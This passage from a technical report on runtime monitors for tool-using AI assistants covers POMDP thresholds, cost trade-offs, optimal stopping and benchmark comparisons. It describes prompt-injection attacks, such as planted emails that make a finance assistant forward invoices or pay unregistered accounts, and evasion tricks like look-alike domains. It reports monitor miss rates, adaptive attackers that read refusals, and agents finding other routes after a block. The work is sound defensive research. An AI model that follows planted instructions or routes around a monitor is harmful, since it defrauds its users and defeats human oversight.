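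The details of a rule affect how many attacks it stops. The researchers tested four monitors against 33 working variants of their attacks. A simple list of permitted tools let through 27, basic checks on arguments let through 18, stricter checks let through 6, and the task-bound monitor let through one. The attacks used tricks such as extra names in a recipient list and look-alike domain endings. Missing rules also increased harm in simulation. Under the strictest monitor, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale when each rule had a 20% chance of being absent.

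Fixed rules also block legitimate work. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work in which such defences reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) tested Progent, a system of programmable rules for tool permissions, on the same benchmark. Progent wrongly flagged 37% of benign cases and missed 47% of risky ones. Those figures come from the developers of a competing defence, which also flagged 37% of benign cases, so their criteria for a false alarm may be unusually loose.

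In the Qwen tests, by contrast, the task-bound monitor didn't reduce task completion. The smaller model even completed more legitimate tasks with the monitor (71%) than without it (50%), because the monitor stopped the model's own mistakes. But the researchers wrote the permissions for 13 known tasks, whereas a finance office receives requests that nobody has listed in advance. The monitor also used the same list of authorised actions that determined whether an attack had succeeded.

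*RATION* derives rules for each request. A language model identifies the type of task, selects limits based on earlier tasks of that type, and extracts explicit constraints from the request, such as the permitted recipient. A deterministic monitor then enforces these limits and constraints. This avoids writing every rule by hand, but if the language model makes an error, the monitor enforces a wrong rule for the whole task.

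### Choosing among permitted actions

The fixed rules can determine which mitigations are available, and the POMDP can choose among them. Let $A(x_t)$ be the set of mitigations that the rules permit given the visible facts $x_t$. The controller chooses

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \in A(x_t)} Q(b_t, x_t, a),$$

where $Q$ is the expected cost of taking mitigation $a$ now and making the best permitted choices afterwards. For the finance assistant, the sets might be:

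| Pending call | Permitted mitigations |
|---|---|
| Search the invoice folder | All six |
| Pay a registered supplier within the usual limit | All six |
| Pay an unregistered account | Human gate, scope down, roll back, end the session |
| Send payroll data to an outsider | Scope down, roll back, end the session |

The fixed rules exclude "allow" for the third and fourth calls, however low the controller's belief that an attack is under way. The payment in the second call satisfies every fixed rule, but the controller may still hold it if that belief is high. The rules must always permit at least one safe response, such as refusing the call. They can also limit the controller itself, for example by preventing it from ending a session halfway through a payroll run.

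If the model were correct, fixed rules could not lower the expected cost, because they remove options. They are useful because they protect against errors in the model, such as an underestimated hazard rate or an attack that no detector recognises. The designer should therefore use them mainly for actions whose harm would be severe and hard to reverse. For everyday decisions, the loss from blocked work is more likely to exceed the benefit.

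The rules should not become looser because another layer seems reliable. In the simulation of taint tracking, the researchers paired weaker fixed rules with human approval. Raising the severity at which a call always needed approval saved reviewers' time, but it increased severe actions from 1.7% to 7.7% of episodes when taint tracking failed completely. A finance controller that dropped the supplier register whenever its belief was low would have a similar weakness.

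### Keeping the set small and reversible

Each mitigation can add transition and observation probabilities to estimate. With three observation symbols, six mitigations need up to 36 probabilities in the two-state model and up to 120 in the four-state model. The designer should start with few mitigations and add another only if it would lead to a better decision in some realistic situation.

The mitigations should also differ in effect. The finance assistant has no tools for executing code, so levels 2 and 3 of SafeHarness would leave it with the same permissions, and the designer could merge them. Holding a payment and withdrawing the payment tool are worth keeping separate, because only holding a payment produces a reviewer's verdict.

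Where possible, the controller should begin with steps it can undo. When it believes there is a 17% chance that the assistant is compromised, about five in six interventions affect a clean assistant. Holding a payment for ten minutes or saving an email as a draft does little damage in those cases. Ending the session does more damage, although saving the employee's request and the finished work would make it easier to restart.

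Each restriction also needs a stated rule for restoring full permissions. If the controller withdraws the message tool when its belief reaches 20% and restores it at 19%, the assistant may lose and regain the tool repeatedly. Restoring it only below 5% avoids this. The policy can use different thresholds for withdrawing and restoring a tool because the current permission level is one of the visible facts.

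A low belief that the assistant is under attack justifies restoring the tool only if the detectors could still have noticed an attack. Otherwise, the controller should first remove the suspicious mail and any notes based on it, then restart the assistant with an empty context and the employee's original request. A person can also review the session and restore the permissions directly. The employee should know which of these steps will return the tool, who can approve it and how long it will take.

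## Setting costs and finding a policy

The controller needs a rule for choosing a mitigation based on its belief. Thresholds such as "no payments above 10%" were guesses. A designer can instead derive them by assigning a cost to each kind of mistake, such as letting a stolen invoice through or holding up a genuine supplier bill.

### What each mitigation is expected to cost

Suppose the designer assigns these costs to four of the mitigations. The units are arbitrary because multiplying every cost by the same positive number does not change any decision.

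| Mitigation | Cost if clean | Cost if compromised | Expected cost at belief $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 100 | $100b$ |
| Scope down | 2 | 27 | $2 + 25b$ |
| Human gate | 5 | 15 | $5 + 10b$ |
| End the session | 13 | 13 | $13$ |

A compromised assistant that acts freely does 100 units of harm per step. Scoping down delays some work, which counts as 2 units, and leaves a quarter of the harm possible through the remaining tools. The human gate's delay and use of the reviewer's time count as 5, and a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful calls lets a tenth of the harm through. Ending the session prevents all further harm but abandons the employee's task, whether or not there was an attack.

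The last column averages the two before it, weighted by the belief:

$$C(b,a) = (1-b)\,C(\text{clean},a) + b\,C(\text{compromised},a).$$

Each expected cost is therefore a straight line in $b$, and the cheapest mitigation can change only where two lines cross. Setting neighbouring costs equal gives three switching points:

$$100b = 2 + 25b \;\Rightarrow\; b = \tfrac{2}{75} \approx 0.027,$$

$$2 + 25b = 5 + 10b \;\Rightarrow\; b = \tfrac{3}{15} = 0.20,$$

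$$5 + 10b = 13 \;\Rightarrow\; b = \tfrac{8}{10} = 0.80.$$

With these costs, the controller should allow a step below 2.7%, scope down between 2.7% and 20%, ask a person between 20% and 80%, and end the session above 80%. The table applies this rule to the four alerts traced earlier.

| Step | Belief | Allow | Scope down | Human gate | End | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 3.30 | 2.83 | 5.33 | 13 | Scope down |
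| 2 | 0.128 | 12.80 | 5.20 | 6.28 | 13 | Scope down |
| 3 | 0.760 | 76.00 | 21.00 | 12.60 | 13 | Human gate |
| 4 | 0.915 | 91.50 | 24.88 | 14.15 | 13 | End the session |

Near a switching point, a wrong choice adds little cost. At step 3, the gate's cost is only 0.4 lower than that of ending the session, so a small error in setting the costs could reverse their order without much harm. Allowing the action at step 2 would be a worse mistake, because its cost is 7.6 higher than that of scoping down.

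Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, prove a general version of this result for a different decision, whether an assistant should stay silent, ask, or help without being asked. With two states and linear values, the best action changes only where the actions' value lines cross. If the slopes also follow a fixed order, the choice moves in one direction as the probability rises. The slopes here are 100, 25, 10 and 0, so a higher belief never leads to a milder mitigation. The proposition also allows for an action that is never best. Review would be such an action here if it cost more than 8.6 instead of 5, and the controller would then go straight from scoping down to ending the session at a belief of 44%.

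### Looking more than one step ahead

These switching points ignore everything after the current step. A reviewer's verdict also improves the next decision, and a comparison of one-step costs gives it no credit for that. The Bellman equation adds the missing part. If $V(b)$ is the lowest expected cost from belief $b$ onwards, then

$$V(b) = \min_{a}\left[\,C(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b_{a,o})\right],$$

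where $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief after mitigation $a$ and observation $o$. The controller pays for the current step, considers each observation that might follow, and assumes that it will act as well as possible afterwards.

Take step 2 of the trace, where the belief is 0.128. Scoping down costs 5.20 and the gate 6.28, so the one-step rule prefers scoping down. Now count two steps without discounting. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of attacks and wrongly objects to 5% of clean actions. The probability of a rejection is

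$$0.128 \times 0.90 + 0.872 \times 0.05 \approx 0.159.$$

Bayes' rule gives the belief after each verdict, and the one-step costs give the best response to it:

| Verdict | Probability | New belief | Cheapest next mitigation | Its expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0.159 | 0.725 | Human gate | 12.25 |
| Approve | 0.841 | 0.015 | Allow | 1.52 |

The second step costs $0.159 \times 12.25 + 0.841 \times 1.52 \approx 3.2$ on average, so asking first costs about $6.28 + 3.2 \approx 9.5$. Scoping down twice costs $2 \times 5.20 = 10.4$. Asking first therefore has the lower average cost over two steps, mostly because an approval lets the assistant return to normal work.

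On the same assumptions, asking first has a lower expected cost than scoping down twice once the belief reaches about 7.5%, well below the one-step switching point of 20%. A controller that compares only immediate costs would therefore wait too long to ask.

Tang and colleagues define the value of a question as how much it improves later decisions, minus the cost of asking. Here the verdict reduces the expected cost of the second step from 5.20 to 3.23, a saving of 1.97, while the gate costs only 1.08 more than scoping down. An answer that could not change any later decision, such as one from a reviewer who approves everything, would have no value as information.

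The result depends on a good reviewer. If the reviewer catches only 87% of harmful calls, both plans cost about the same, and below that rate scoping down twice has the lower cost. A company whose reviewers tire easily should recalculate the thresholds with their measured catch rate.

The calculation ignores that, between steps, the assistant may become compromised and the detectors produce a new reading. When both are included, using the example's hazard rate of 0.01 and three detector symbols, asking first costs about 9.6 and scoping down first costs about 10.1. Asking first is still better, but its advantage is half as large because the detectors supply some of the same information anyway. The calculation also assumes that every call from a compromised assistant is harmful, so it overstates how much evidence a verdict provides.

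The two-step problem also shows that the cost of ending the session is ambiguous. If the 13 units cover all the abandoned work, ending the session is the best choice above a belief of about 25%, because every other mitigation incurs a further cost at the second step. If the company instead loses 13 units for each step the assistant would have worked, the threshold rises to about 88%. In the one-step problem, the threshold is 80% either way. The designer should estimate how much work a typical session has left and set the cost of ending it accordingly, which is possible because the number of completed steps is observable.

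### When the harm is large

A harm of 100 might suit a leaked invoice. For a large payment, suppose the harm is 1,000. Scoping down still leaves a quarter of that harm, and using the reviewer leaves a tenth. The switching point between allowing and scoping down then solves $1{,}000b = 2 + 250b$, which gives $b \approx 0.0027$.

After a long run of quiet steps, the controller's belief settles at about 1.3%, nearly five times this threshold. The assistant would therefore remain restricted however well it behaved. With a harm of $H$, the three one-step switching points are $2.67/H$, $20/H$ and $80/H$:

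| Harm | Scope down above | Ask a person above | End the session above | Best choice in a quiet session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | Never | Never | Allow |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Allow |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.020 | 0.080 | Scope down |
| 10,000 | 0.00027 | 0.0020 | 0.0080 | End the session |

The controller can apply a fixed restriction and ignore the belief when every belief it can realistically reach leads to the same mitigation. If the harm is below about 2.7, as it might be for a file search, allowing the call is the best choice even when the assistant is certainly compromised. If the harm is above about 6,300, even a quiet session is too risky to continue with the call available, so the assistant should not have the tool. Between these values the belief matters, and at a harm of 100 the controller uses it to decide whether to restrict the assistant. At 1,000, the restriction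 is permanent in practice, and the controller uses the belief only to decide when to add a reviewer or end the session.

The designer can use this calculation to sort the assistant's tools before building a controller. If a permanent limit on payments is the best choice at every belief below 2%, and the belief rarely exceeds that level, a company could set the limit once and skip estimating an observation model.

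A lower hazard rate or better detectors can make normal operation possible again. With the harm at 1,000, a quiet session would fall below the threshold if the hazard rate were about 0.2% per step instead of 1%, perhaps because a separate assistant without payment tools read the outside mail. It would also fall below the threshold if the detectors stayed quiet on only about 19% of a compromised assistant's steps, instead of the 50% in the example.

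### Optimal stopping and its threshold theorems

In the finance example, the one-step rule consists of thresholds because the costs are straight lines. It is less obvious that the best policy over many steps also consists of thresholds, but Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, prove that it does for a model of network intrusions.

Their defender watches counts of alerts and login attempts in a company network. An intrusion begins with probability 0.01 at each step, the same rate as in the finance example, and then persists. At each step the defender either continues or takes the next of $L$ defensive actions, called "stops", in a fixed order. The last stop blocks all outside access and ends the episode. The defender earns 1 for each step of normal service and loses $10/L$ for each step under intrusion if it continues. A stop earns nothing before an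 intrusion and $50/(4l)$ during one, where $l$ is the number of stops remaining, so later stops earn more.

With one stop available, there is a threshold $\alpha^*$ such that an optimal defender stops exactly when

$$b \ge \alpha^*.$$

The expected reward for stopping is linear in the belief $b$, and the value of behaving optimally is a convex function that never falls below it. Stopping is optimal where the two are equal, which can happen only on a single interval. Stopping is optimal at $b = 1$, so that interval runs from some $\alpha^*$ up to 1.

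With several stops, Hammar and Stadler prove that the sets of beliefs at which stopping is optimal are nested. If stopping is right with one stop left, it is also right at the same belief with two or more left. Under a further condition on the observations, each set is an interval with its own threshold, and

$$\alpha_1^* \ge \alpha_2^* \ge \dots \ge \alpha_L^*,$$

where the subscript counts the stops remaining. The defender thus takes its opening action on the weakest evidence and saves the final one, blocking the gateway, for the strongest.

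The further condition is total positivity of order 2. With two states, this means the likelihood ratio must not fall as observations become more severe, and the three symbols in the finance example satisfy it. Hammar and Stadler judge the condition reasonable for their measured alert distributions but don't claim to have verified it exactly.

A controller that compares only immediate rewards can also act too early. With a single stop, the immediate reward for stopping exceeds that for continuing by $22.5b - 1$, so the controller would stop at any belief above 4.4%. But the stop ends all service, and at the start an intrusion is on average 100 steps away. Hammar and Stadler searched for a good threshold for a single-threshold baseline policy and settled on 0.75. When an action is final, waiting for better evidence has a value that the immediate rewards don't include. Asking a person, by contrast,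 supplies evidence, and the controller can reverse it.

### Results on the network test bed

Hammar and Stadler copied a network of 31 components in software containers and used the alerts and logins they measured there to train policies in a faster simulator. The defender's three stopping actions were revoking user certificates, blocking addresses that the intrusion detector had flagged, and blocking the gateway.

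Of three scripted attackers, the novice needed one stop, the experienced attacker two and the expert three. The novice guessed passwords by brute force and scanned the network noisily. The experienced attacker scanned more quietly and mixed password guessing with software exploits. The expert used no brute force, and its alerts mostly overlapped with those of normal operation.

The researchers trained a separate policy against each attacker for 10,000 simulated episodes, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. They evaluated each policy in 500 simulated episodes and five episodes on the emulated network. The learned policies prevented nearly all intrusions and rarely acted before one had started. They received much more reward than a defender that stopped at every alert or a standard intrusion prevention system, and came close to an ideal defender that knew exactly when the intrusion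 started. The policies performed slightly worse on the emulated network than in simulation.

The policies did worse against the two quieter attackers, and more often stopped before the intrusion began. Each policy faced the kind of attacker it had trained on, but a real defender doesn't know in advance whether the intruder will be a novice or an expert, so the results probably overstate what a single policy would achieve. Five emulated episodes per evaluation are also too few to measure rare failures.

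### Where an agent session breaks the assumptions

An agent session differs from this model in several ways that affect the theorem:

- The defender can only choose when to act, because the actions come in a fixed order and each is available once. A runtime controller can choose among mitigations, repeat them and restore tools.
- The defender's actions don't affect the distribution of alerts. Scoping down and the human gate both change what a runtime controller observes.
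- An intrusion continues until the defender has used all the required stops. Rolling back a session can return a compromised assistant to a clean state with a single action.
- The loss per step under intrusion is constant. The harm a hijacked assistant can do depends on whether it is about to search a folder or pay an invoice.
- The attacker begins at a random time and follows a script. An injection can arrive only when the assistant reads outside content, and its author may have written it to avoid the detectors.

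Some of these problems have simple solutions. If the harm or the hazard depends on visible facts, the designer can compute separate thresholds for each combination of those facts.

A third hidden state is harder to handle. If a session can be clean, exposed or compromised, the belief has two free numbers, and the boundary between two mitigations becomes a curve on a triangle. A controller that uses only the probability of compromise would treat a 10% chance of compromise the same way in an otherwise clean session as in one that almost certainly contains planted text. The two sessions need different responses, because removing the suspicious email is worthwhile in the second.

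Actions that gather information also complicate the ordering. Tang and colleagues don't assume that asking, assisting and acting fall on a single scale. In the two-step finance problem with a one-off cost of 13 for ending the session, asking is best between about 7.5% and 25%. More steps or another reviewer would change these boundaries, and no theorem guarantees that each would remain a single point. Thresholds are still sensible for the finance controller because employees can understand them and auditors can check them, but the designer should compare them with a numerical solution of the full model before calling them optimal.

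### How soon any detector can react

*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) presents an earlier single-stop model, where the only action is to block the gateway. Hammar and Stadler note that researchers often call this type of problem quickest change detection. In such problems, observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and a monitor has to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising too many before it.

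The theory of quickest change detection provides a limit on how fast a monitor can be. Let $\gamma_0$ be the average number of clean steps between false alarms. As $\gamma_0$ grows, the smallest possible average delay in the worst case approaches

$$\frac{\ln \gamma_0}{D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)},$$

where $D$ is the divergence between the compromised and clean observations. The formula compares the evidence a monitor needs, $\ln \gamma_0$, with the evidence it receives at each step. CUSUM reaches this limit when false alarms are rare.

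The finance assistant's three symbols supply 0.666 nats per step. If the company tolerates one false alarm in 1,000 steps, or one in twenty 50-step sessions, the limit is $6.91/0.666 \approx 10$ steps. In the example, the assistant reads the planted email at step 3 and forwards the invoices at step 7. To detect the attack within those four steps at the same false-alarm rate, the controller would need about 1.7 nats per step from its detectors. The formula is only approximate for such short delays, and a strong alert can by chance raise the alarm sooner. Still, a controller with these detectors cannot rely on detecting the attack in time, so it should hold the outgoing message for approval even at a moderate belief that an attack is under way.

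Real monitors can be much slower than the limit. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies the theory to a monitor that watches a language model's output for the start of a false statement. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the estimated limit is a delay of 1.3 tokens. A trained recurrent network took 11 to 13 tokens on the false statements it caught. It missed more than two-thirds of the false statements, and including those raised the average delay to 56 to 66 tokens. The delay exceeded the limit mainly because the network's score used less than a quarter of the information in its inputs. The study involved no attacker, but a designer who estimates a divergence for injection detectors should expect a similar gap between the formula and the measured delay.

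Itkin also shows how change detection fits the belief-based approach. If the hidden state follows a two-state Markov model, the rule with the smallest expected delay for a given false-alarm level raises an alarm when the probability that the change has happened reaches a threshold. The basic detection problem has only this one alarm, while a POMDP lets the controller choose among responses, so it can scope down on weak evidence and wait for more before ending the session.

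### Computing the policy from the model

For a model as small as the finance example, a designer can solve the Bellman equation almost directly. With two hidden states, the belief is one number between 0 and 1, so a grid in steps of 0.001 covers it with 1,001 points. The program starts with $V = 0$ everywhere, computes the right-hand side of the equation at each point, and repeats with the new values until they stop changing. With four mitigations, three symbols and twelve combinations of visible facts, one pass takes about 144,000 small calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. The result is a lookup table that an engineer can inspect.

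An exact solution needs no grid, because the expected cost of any fixed plan is a straight line when plotted against the belief, and $V$ is the lower edge of all these lines. But the number of plans grows quickly. With four mitigations and three symbols, there are up to 256 two-step plans and 67 million three-step plans. An algorithm can discard most of them because they are never the best at any belief, but in larger models too many remain. Hammar and Stadler cite the result that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, so in practice no known method is fast on all of them.

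Point-based methods save work by computing good plans only for a sample of the beliefs that the controller is likely to reach. Hammar and Stadler tested one such method, Heuristic Search Value Iteration (HSVI), on their network problem. It did not converge in the time they measured, while two learning methods came close to an optimal policy within an hour. The finance problem would be much easier to solve because its controller has only three symbols, far fewer than the possible combinations of alert and login counts in the network problem.

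Both approaches take the transition and observation models as given. If the designer estimates a likelihood ratio as 20 and the true value is 12, the program will compute the best policy for the wrong problem, and more numerical precision will not correct the error. Re-solving a small model with several plausible hazard rates and likelihood ratios takes little time and shows which thresholds the data can support.

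### Learning a policy by simulation

A designer who can simulate sessions can search for good thresholds directly instead of solving the equation. Hammar and Stadler's algorithm, T-SPSA, does this. It starts with random thresholds and moves each one slightly up or down at random. It then simulates one episode with these changes and one with the opposite changes, and shifts the thresholds in the direction that gave the better result. After thousands of repetitions, it reaches thresholds that small changes don't improve. These may be only a poor local solution, so Hammar and Stadler restarted the search from different points.

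T-SPSA learned much faster than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm, because it had only one number to learn for each stop. It also did better than the baseline with a single threshold of 0.75. Considering only threshold policies would be a disadvantage if the best policy had another form, as it might in an agent session.

This test used scripted attackers. Hammar's later thesis replaces the script with game models in which the attacker also chooses a strategy.

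### Learning from branched runs

Logs of past sessions show what happened after the mitigation that the controller chose, but not what would have happened after another one. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, obtain the missing outcomes by copying a simulated environment at a decision point and trying every option. Their controller, SURE-Act, chooses among four types of action for a tool-using agent: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. In each copy, they forced one type of action for a single turn and then let the agent finish the task by itself. They scored the result as

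$$y = s - \lambda c - \eta r,$$

where $s$ records whether the task succeeded, $c$ is the cost of the interaction, and $r$ records whether the agent took an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The data contain 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool use. A small language model learned to predict the three parts of the score and to rank the options.

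When the controller intervened at 93% of decision points, the agent's overall score fell by 0.071. The researchers then added a rule that returned control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller had proposed the same type of action three times in a row. Interventions fell to 23% of decision points, and the score rose to 0.034 above the unassisted agent's. The training method probably explains why frequent intervention hurt performance. Each branch measures one intervention followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so the branch scores provide little evidence about the effect of a long series of interventions. The Bellman equation, however, assumes that the controller continues to act well at every later step.

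Liu and colleagues describe their finding as one about task competence, and their results don't show an improvement in safety. Critical errors increased with the controller in every evaluation that reports them separately. The training data contain little information about these errors, which occurred in only 3.4% to 4.8% of branches for each of the four action types. In the reported training configuration, a critical error also carried the same penalty as a failed task, whereas a finance office would probably want a much larger penalty for an unauthorised payment.

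The scores were also noisy. In three repeated labelling runs, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points the runs shared. The researchers could not establish that the trained controller improved the agent more than a fixed schedule that intervened about as often.

The experiments had no attacker. A designer could adapt the method by copying a session just after the assistant reads a planted email, trying each mitigation and recording whether the invoices leave the company. Each copy would need several runs, since one run isn't enough to estimate a mitigation's average cost. The harm term would also need a much larger weight.

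### A learned safety monitor with a fallback

Average cost can conceal a catastrophe behind many small savings. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, instead learn how close an agent will come to failure. They define a margin $\ell(s)$ that is positive in safe states and negative after a failure. For a shopping agent, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The safety value of a situation is the smallest margin that the agent will ever reach if it tries as hard as possible to stay safe:

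$$V_{\text{safe}}(z) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,\ell(s_t),$$

where $z$ is the agent's internal summary of what it has seen. A version of the Bellman equation computes this value by taking the minimum over time where the usual equation takes a sum.

The guardrail, called ReGuard, consists of a monitor that predicts the safety value of a proposed action and a fallback policy that supplies a safer action when that value is too low. Pandya and colleagues trained both together with reinforcement learning, using a one-billion-parameter language model.

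In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A guardrail with access to the true state succeeded in 85.2%. ReGuard's main weakness was overestimating the chance of recovery. The monitor detected only 56% of the actions that would lead to failure despite the fallback. In a shopping task, the agent had to bring the cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the language model it was based on. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training.

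The driving experiment also shows why the monitor has to look more than one action ahead. The researchers paired a fallback policy with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. This hardly improved the success rate, because the warning often came too late to steer around the obstacle. The finance controller would have a similar problem if it flagged a risk only at the moment of payment, when the reviewer had already gone home.

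Pandya and colleagues did not test against an attacker who plants instructions. They note that training needs a simulator with reliable information about safety outcomes. For the finance assistant, such a simulator would need realistic planted emails as well as bank transfers. A margin based on money lost would not measure the risk of leaking a confidential document, so the designer would need a separate margin for leaks.

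| Method | What it requires | Tested under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| HSVI, a point-based solver | Transition probabilities, observation probabilities and costs | Yes, with simulated network intruders, but it did not converge in the measured time |
| T-SPSA | A simulator, and a policy that thresholds can describe | Yes, with scripted network intruders in simulation and on an emulated network |
| SURE-Act | An environment that the designer can copy and score | No |
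| ReGuard | A simulator with reliable safety outcomes | No |

None of these tests involved indirect prompt injection. For the finance assistant, solving a small model on a grid is the best start, because the designer can see how each threshold depends on the costs and probabilities. A learned controller becomes more attractive when there are too many visible facts for a table, provided the training runs include attacks.

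### Limiting the probability of a severe loss

A company may not be able to say whether a fraudulent payment is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a short delay. It may find it easier to say how often it could tolerate one. Tang and colleagues allow an action only if

$$\Pr_{s \sim b}\left[L(s,a) > H_{\max}\right] \le \epsilon,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $H_{\max}$ the largest acceptable loss and $\epsilon$ the highest tolerated probability of exceeding it. The controller then chooses the cheapest of the permitted actions. Savings elsewhere cannot compensate for breaking the limit.

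For the finance assistant, suppose a harmful call that gets through always causes a severe loss. If the assistant is compromised, the probability of such a loss in one step is 1 if the controller allows the step, 0.25 if it scopes down, 0.10 if it uses the human gate and 0 if it ends the session. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the controller may allow a step only when its belief that the assistant is compromised is at most 2%. It may scope down up to 8% and use the gate up to 20%.

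| Belief | Lowest average cost | Lowest average cost within the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | Scope down | Scope down |
| 0.128 | Scope down | Human gate |
| 0.760 | Human gate | End the session |
| 0.915 | End the session | End the session |

The limit makes the controller stricter at two of the four steps. The thresholds stay the same if the harm rises from 100 to 1,000, because any loss above $H_{\max}$ counts equally. This helps when nobody can estimate the harm, but the limit also treats a payment just above the acceptable loss the same as one that would bankrupt the company. Using the limit together with average costs reduces this problem.

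A limit on the risk per step can still allow a high risk over a session. Fifty steps with a 2% risk each could, in the worst case, make a severe loss almost certain. If the company wants at most a 2% risk per session and divides it equally, each step may carry only 0.04%. In a quiet session with a belief of 1.3%, even the human gate leaves a risk of 0.13%, so the controller would have to end every session. An equal division is pessimistic, because it counts the same compromise at many steps. But if only ending the session satisfies the limit with the present detectors, the company has to change the assistant's tools or tolerate more risk.

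Tang and colleagues also put budgets on costs that accumulate, such as interruptions to the user. The finance office could use such a budget to set the cost of a review. If it has staff for 20 reviews a day, the designer can start with a cost of 5 per review, simulate a normal day, and raise the cost until the policy triggers 20 reviews on average. If the resulting policy lets too many dangerous payments through, the company can compare the expected losses with the salary of another reviewer.

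## Testing the controller, also against attackers who adapt

The thresholds derived so far are only as accurate as the hazard rate, likelihood ratios and costs used to derive them. A test must show whether the controller reduces harm with the real assistant, how much it disrupts ordinary work, and whether it still helps after attackers adapt to it.

### Separate tasks for each stage

The designer needs data at four stages and should use different tasks for each:

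1. Detector tasks, to train the detectors and set their alarm levels
2. Model tasks, to estimate the hazard rate and how often each symbol occurs in each state
3. Cost tasks, to tune the costs, thresholds and review budget
4. Final tasks, which stay unused until the designer has frozen everything else

Reusing tasks makes the controller overconfident. Suppose the designer measures the strong alert on emails that the detector saw in training and gets a likelihood ratio of 20, while the ratio on new emails is 8. A strong alert at the first step should then raise the belief to 7.5%, but the controller will raise it to 17%.

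The split should separate tasks, not runs. If the designer rewrites one planted email in fifty ways, all fifty versions belong in the same set. Together they provide little more evidence than one email, just as Corll warned about repeated runs. Company and supplier names should also differ between sets.

The tests should match each attacked session with a similar harmless one. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training the guardrail that approves or rejects an agent's actions, pairs each harmful objective with a benign one in the same setting and with the same tools. For the finance assistant, one version of a task might contain a genuine change of bank details and the other a fraudulent one. A controller that distrusts every change of bank details would then fail the genuine version.

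The final set also has to be large enough to estimate the rate of rare, severe losses. If none occur in 300 independent attacked sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions without a severe loss.

### Live runs

The designer can test the belief update on recorded sessions, but only up to the step where the controller would have chosen a different mitigation, because the rest of the recording depends on the mitigation that was actually used.

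Suppose a log shows the assistant forwarding the invoices at step 7, and the controller would have withdrawn the message tool at step 4. A replay would count this as a prevented theft. In a live run, the assistant might share the invoices by link instead. Agents in Ma and colleagues' experiments looked for other routes after a failure. The assistant might also stop following the planted instruction, or fail to send a message that the employee wanted. The detectors' readings would also differ from those in the log.

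The final test therefore has to run the assistant, its tools and the controller together, using test accounts. To compare two controllers, the designer can copy a session just before their first disagreement and run each controller several times from that point.

### What current benchmarks lack

No public benchmark provides all of this. AgentDojo is widely used, which makes results easy to compare, but its tasks are short and its standard attacks don't adapt to the defence. AgentDyn is more useful for measuring false alarms because it includes harmless emails that ask the agent to do things.

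*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tests an OpenClaw agent in a more realistic setting, a live virtual machine with test accounts for email and group chats, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance. It checks outgoing mail and transaction records to determine whether an attack had a real effect. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of cases. However, 150 of the 169 cases combine the same ten templates with five goals and three places to put the attack text, so the cases are less varied than their number suggests.

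Zhao and colleagues' defence can allow a tool call, send it to a person or block it. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence stopped every attack that would otherwise have reached its goal, although they note that they tailored it to the benchmark. It interrupted 1.00% of 899 harmless tool calls. At that rate, if interruptions were independent, about 40% of harmless 50-call sessions would include at least one.

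Man and colleagues built FORK-World, a set of 677 scenarios taken from existing benchmarks, in which the attacker reads the guardrail's messages and adapts its next attempt to them. Without a guardrail, AgentDojo's fixed attacks on two frontier models succeeded in 0.1% to 0.2% of cases, while attacks in comparable FORK-World scenarios succeeded in 66.3% to 73.9%. Adaptation explains only part of this difference, because the FORK-World attacker also gets five attempts and can rewrite the user's message before the agent sees it.

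AgentCanary, the main benchmark in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, covers planted text, poisoned memory and poisoned add-ons. The study's adaptive attacks apply only to hostile requests from the user.

| Benchmark | Useful for | What a designer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Comparison with published defences | Longer sessions, attackers who adapt, the step at which compromise begins |
| AgentDyn | False alarms on legitimate requests in incoming text | Attackers who adapt, the step at which compromise begins |
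| LivePI | Real side effects of tool calls | More varied attacks, harmless versions of the same tasks, reviewers' time |
| FORK-World | Attackers who read refusals | Attackers limited to planted text, mitigations beyond approve and reject |
| AgentCanary | Poisoned memory and add-ons | Adaptive attacks through incoming mail |

The missing step labels matter most because, if a benchmark records only whether the attacker succeeded, evaluators can't tell how soon the controller responded or whether a belief of 30% was right. In a test environment, the designer can add the labels by comparing attacked and clean runs, as *CoDeL* does.

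### Baselines with the same detectors

If the controller has better detectors than its competitors, a comparison mostly measures the detectors. All the baselines should therefore receive the same readings:

| Baseline | What it does | What the controller has to show against it |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Chooses a mitigation from the current symbol alone | That earlier alerts improve decisions |
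| Running sum | Adds up log-likelihood ratios and acts at fixed totals | That a hazard rate and a model of mitigations are worth estimating |
| Fixed restriction | Limits payments and outside messages from the first step | That the belief is necessary at all |
| Gate on every sensitive call | Sends every payment and outside message to a person | That it saves reviewers' time without letting much more harm through |

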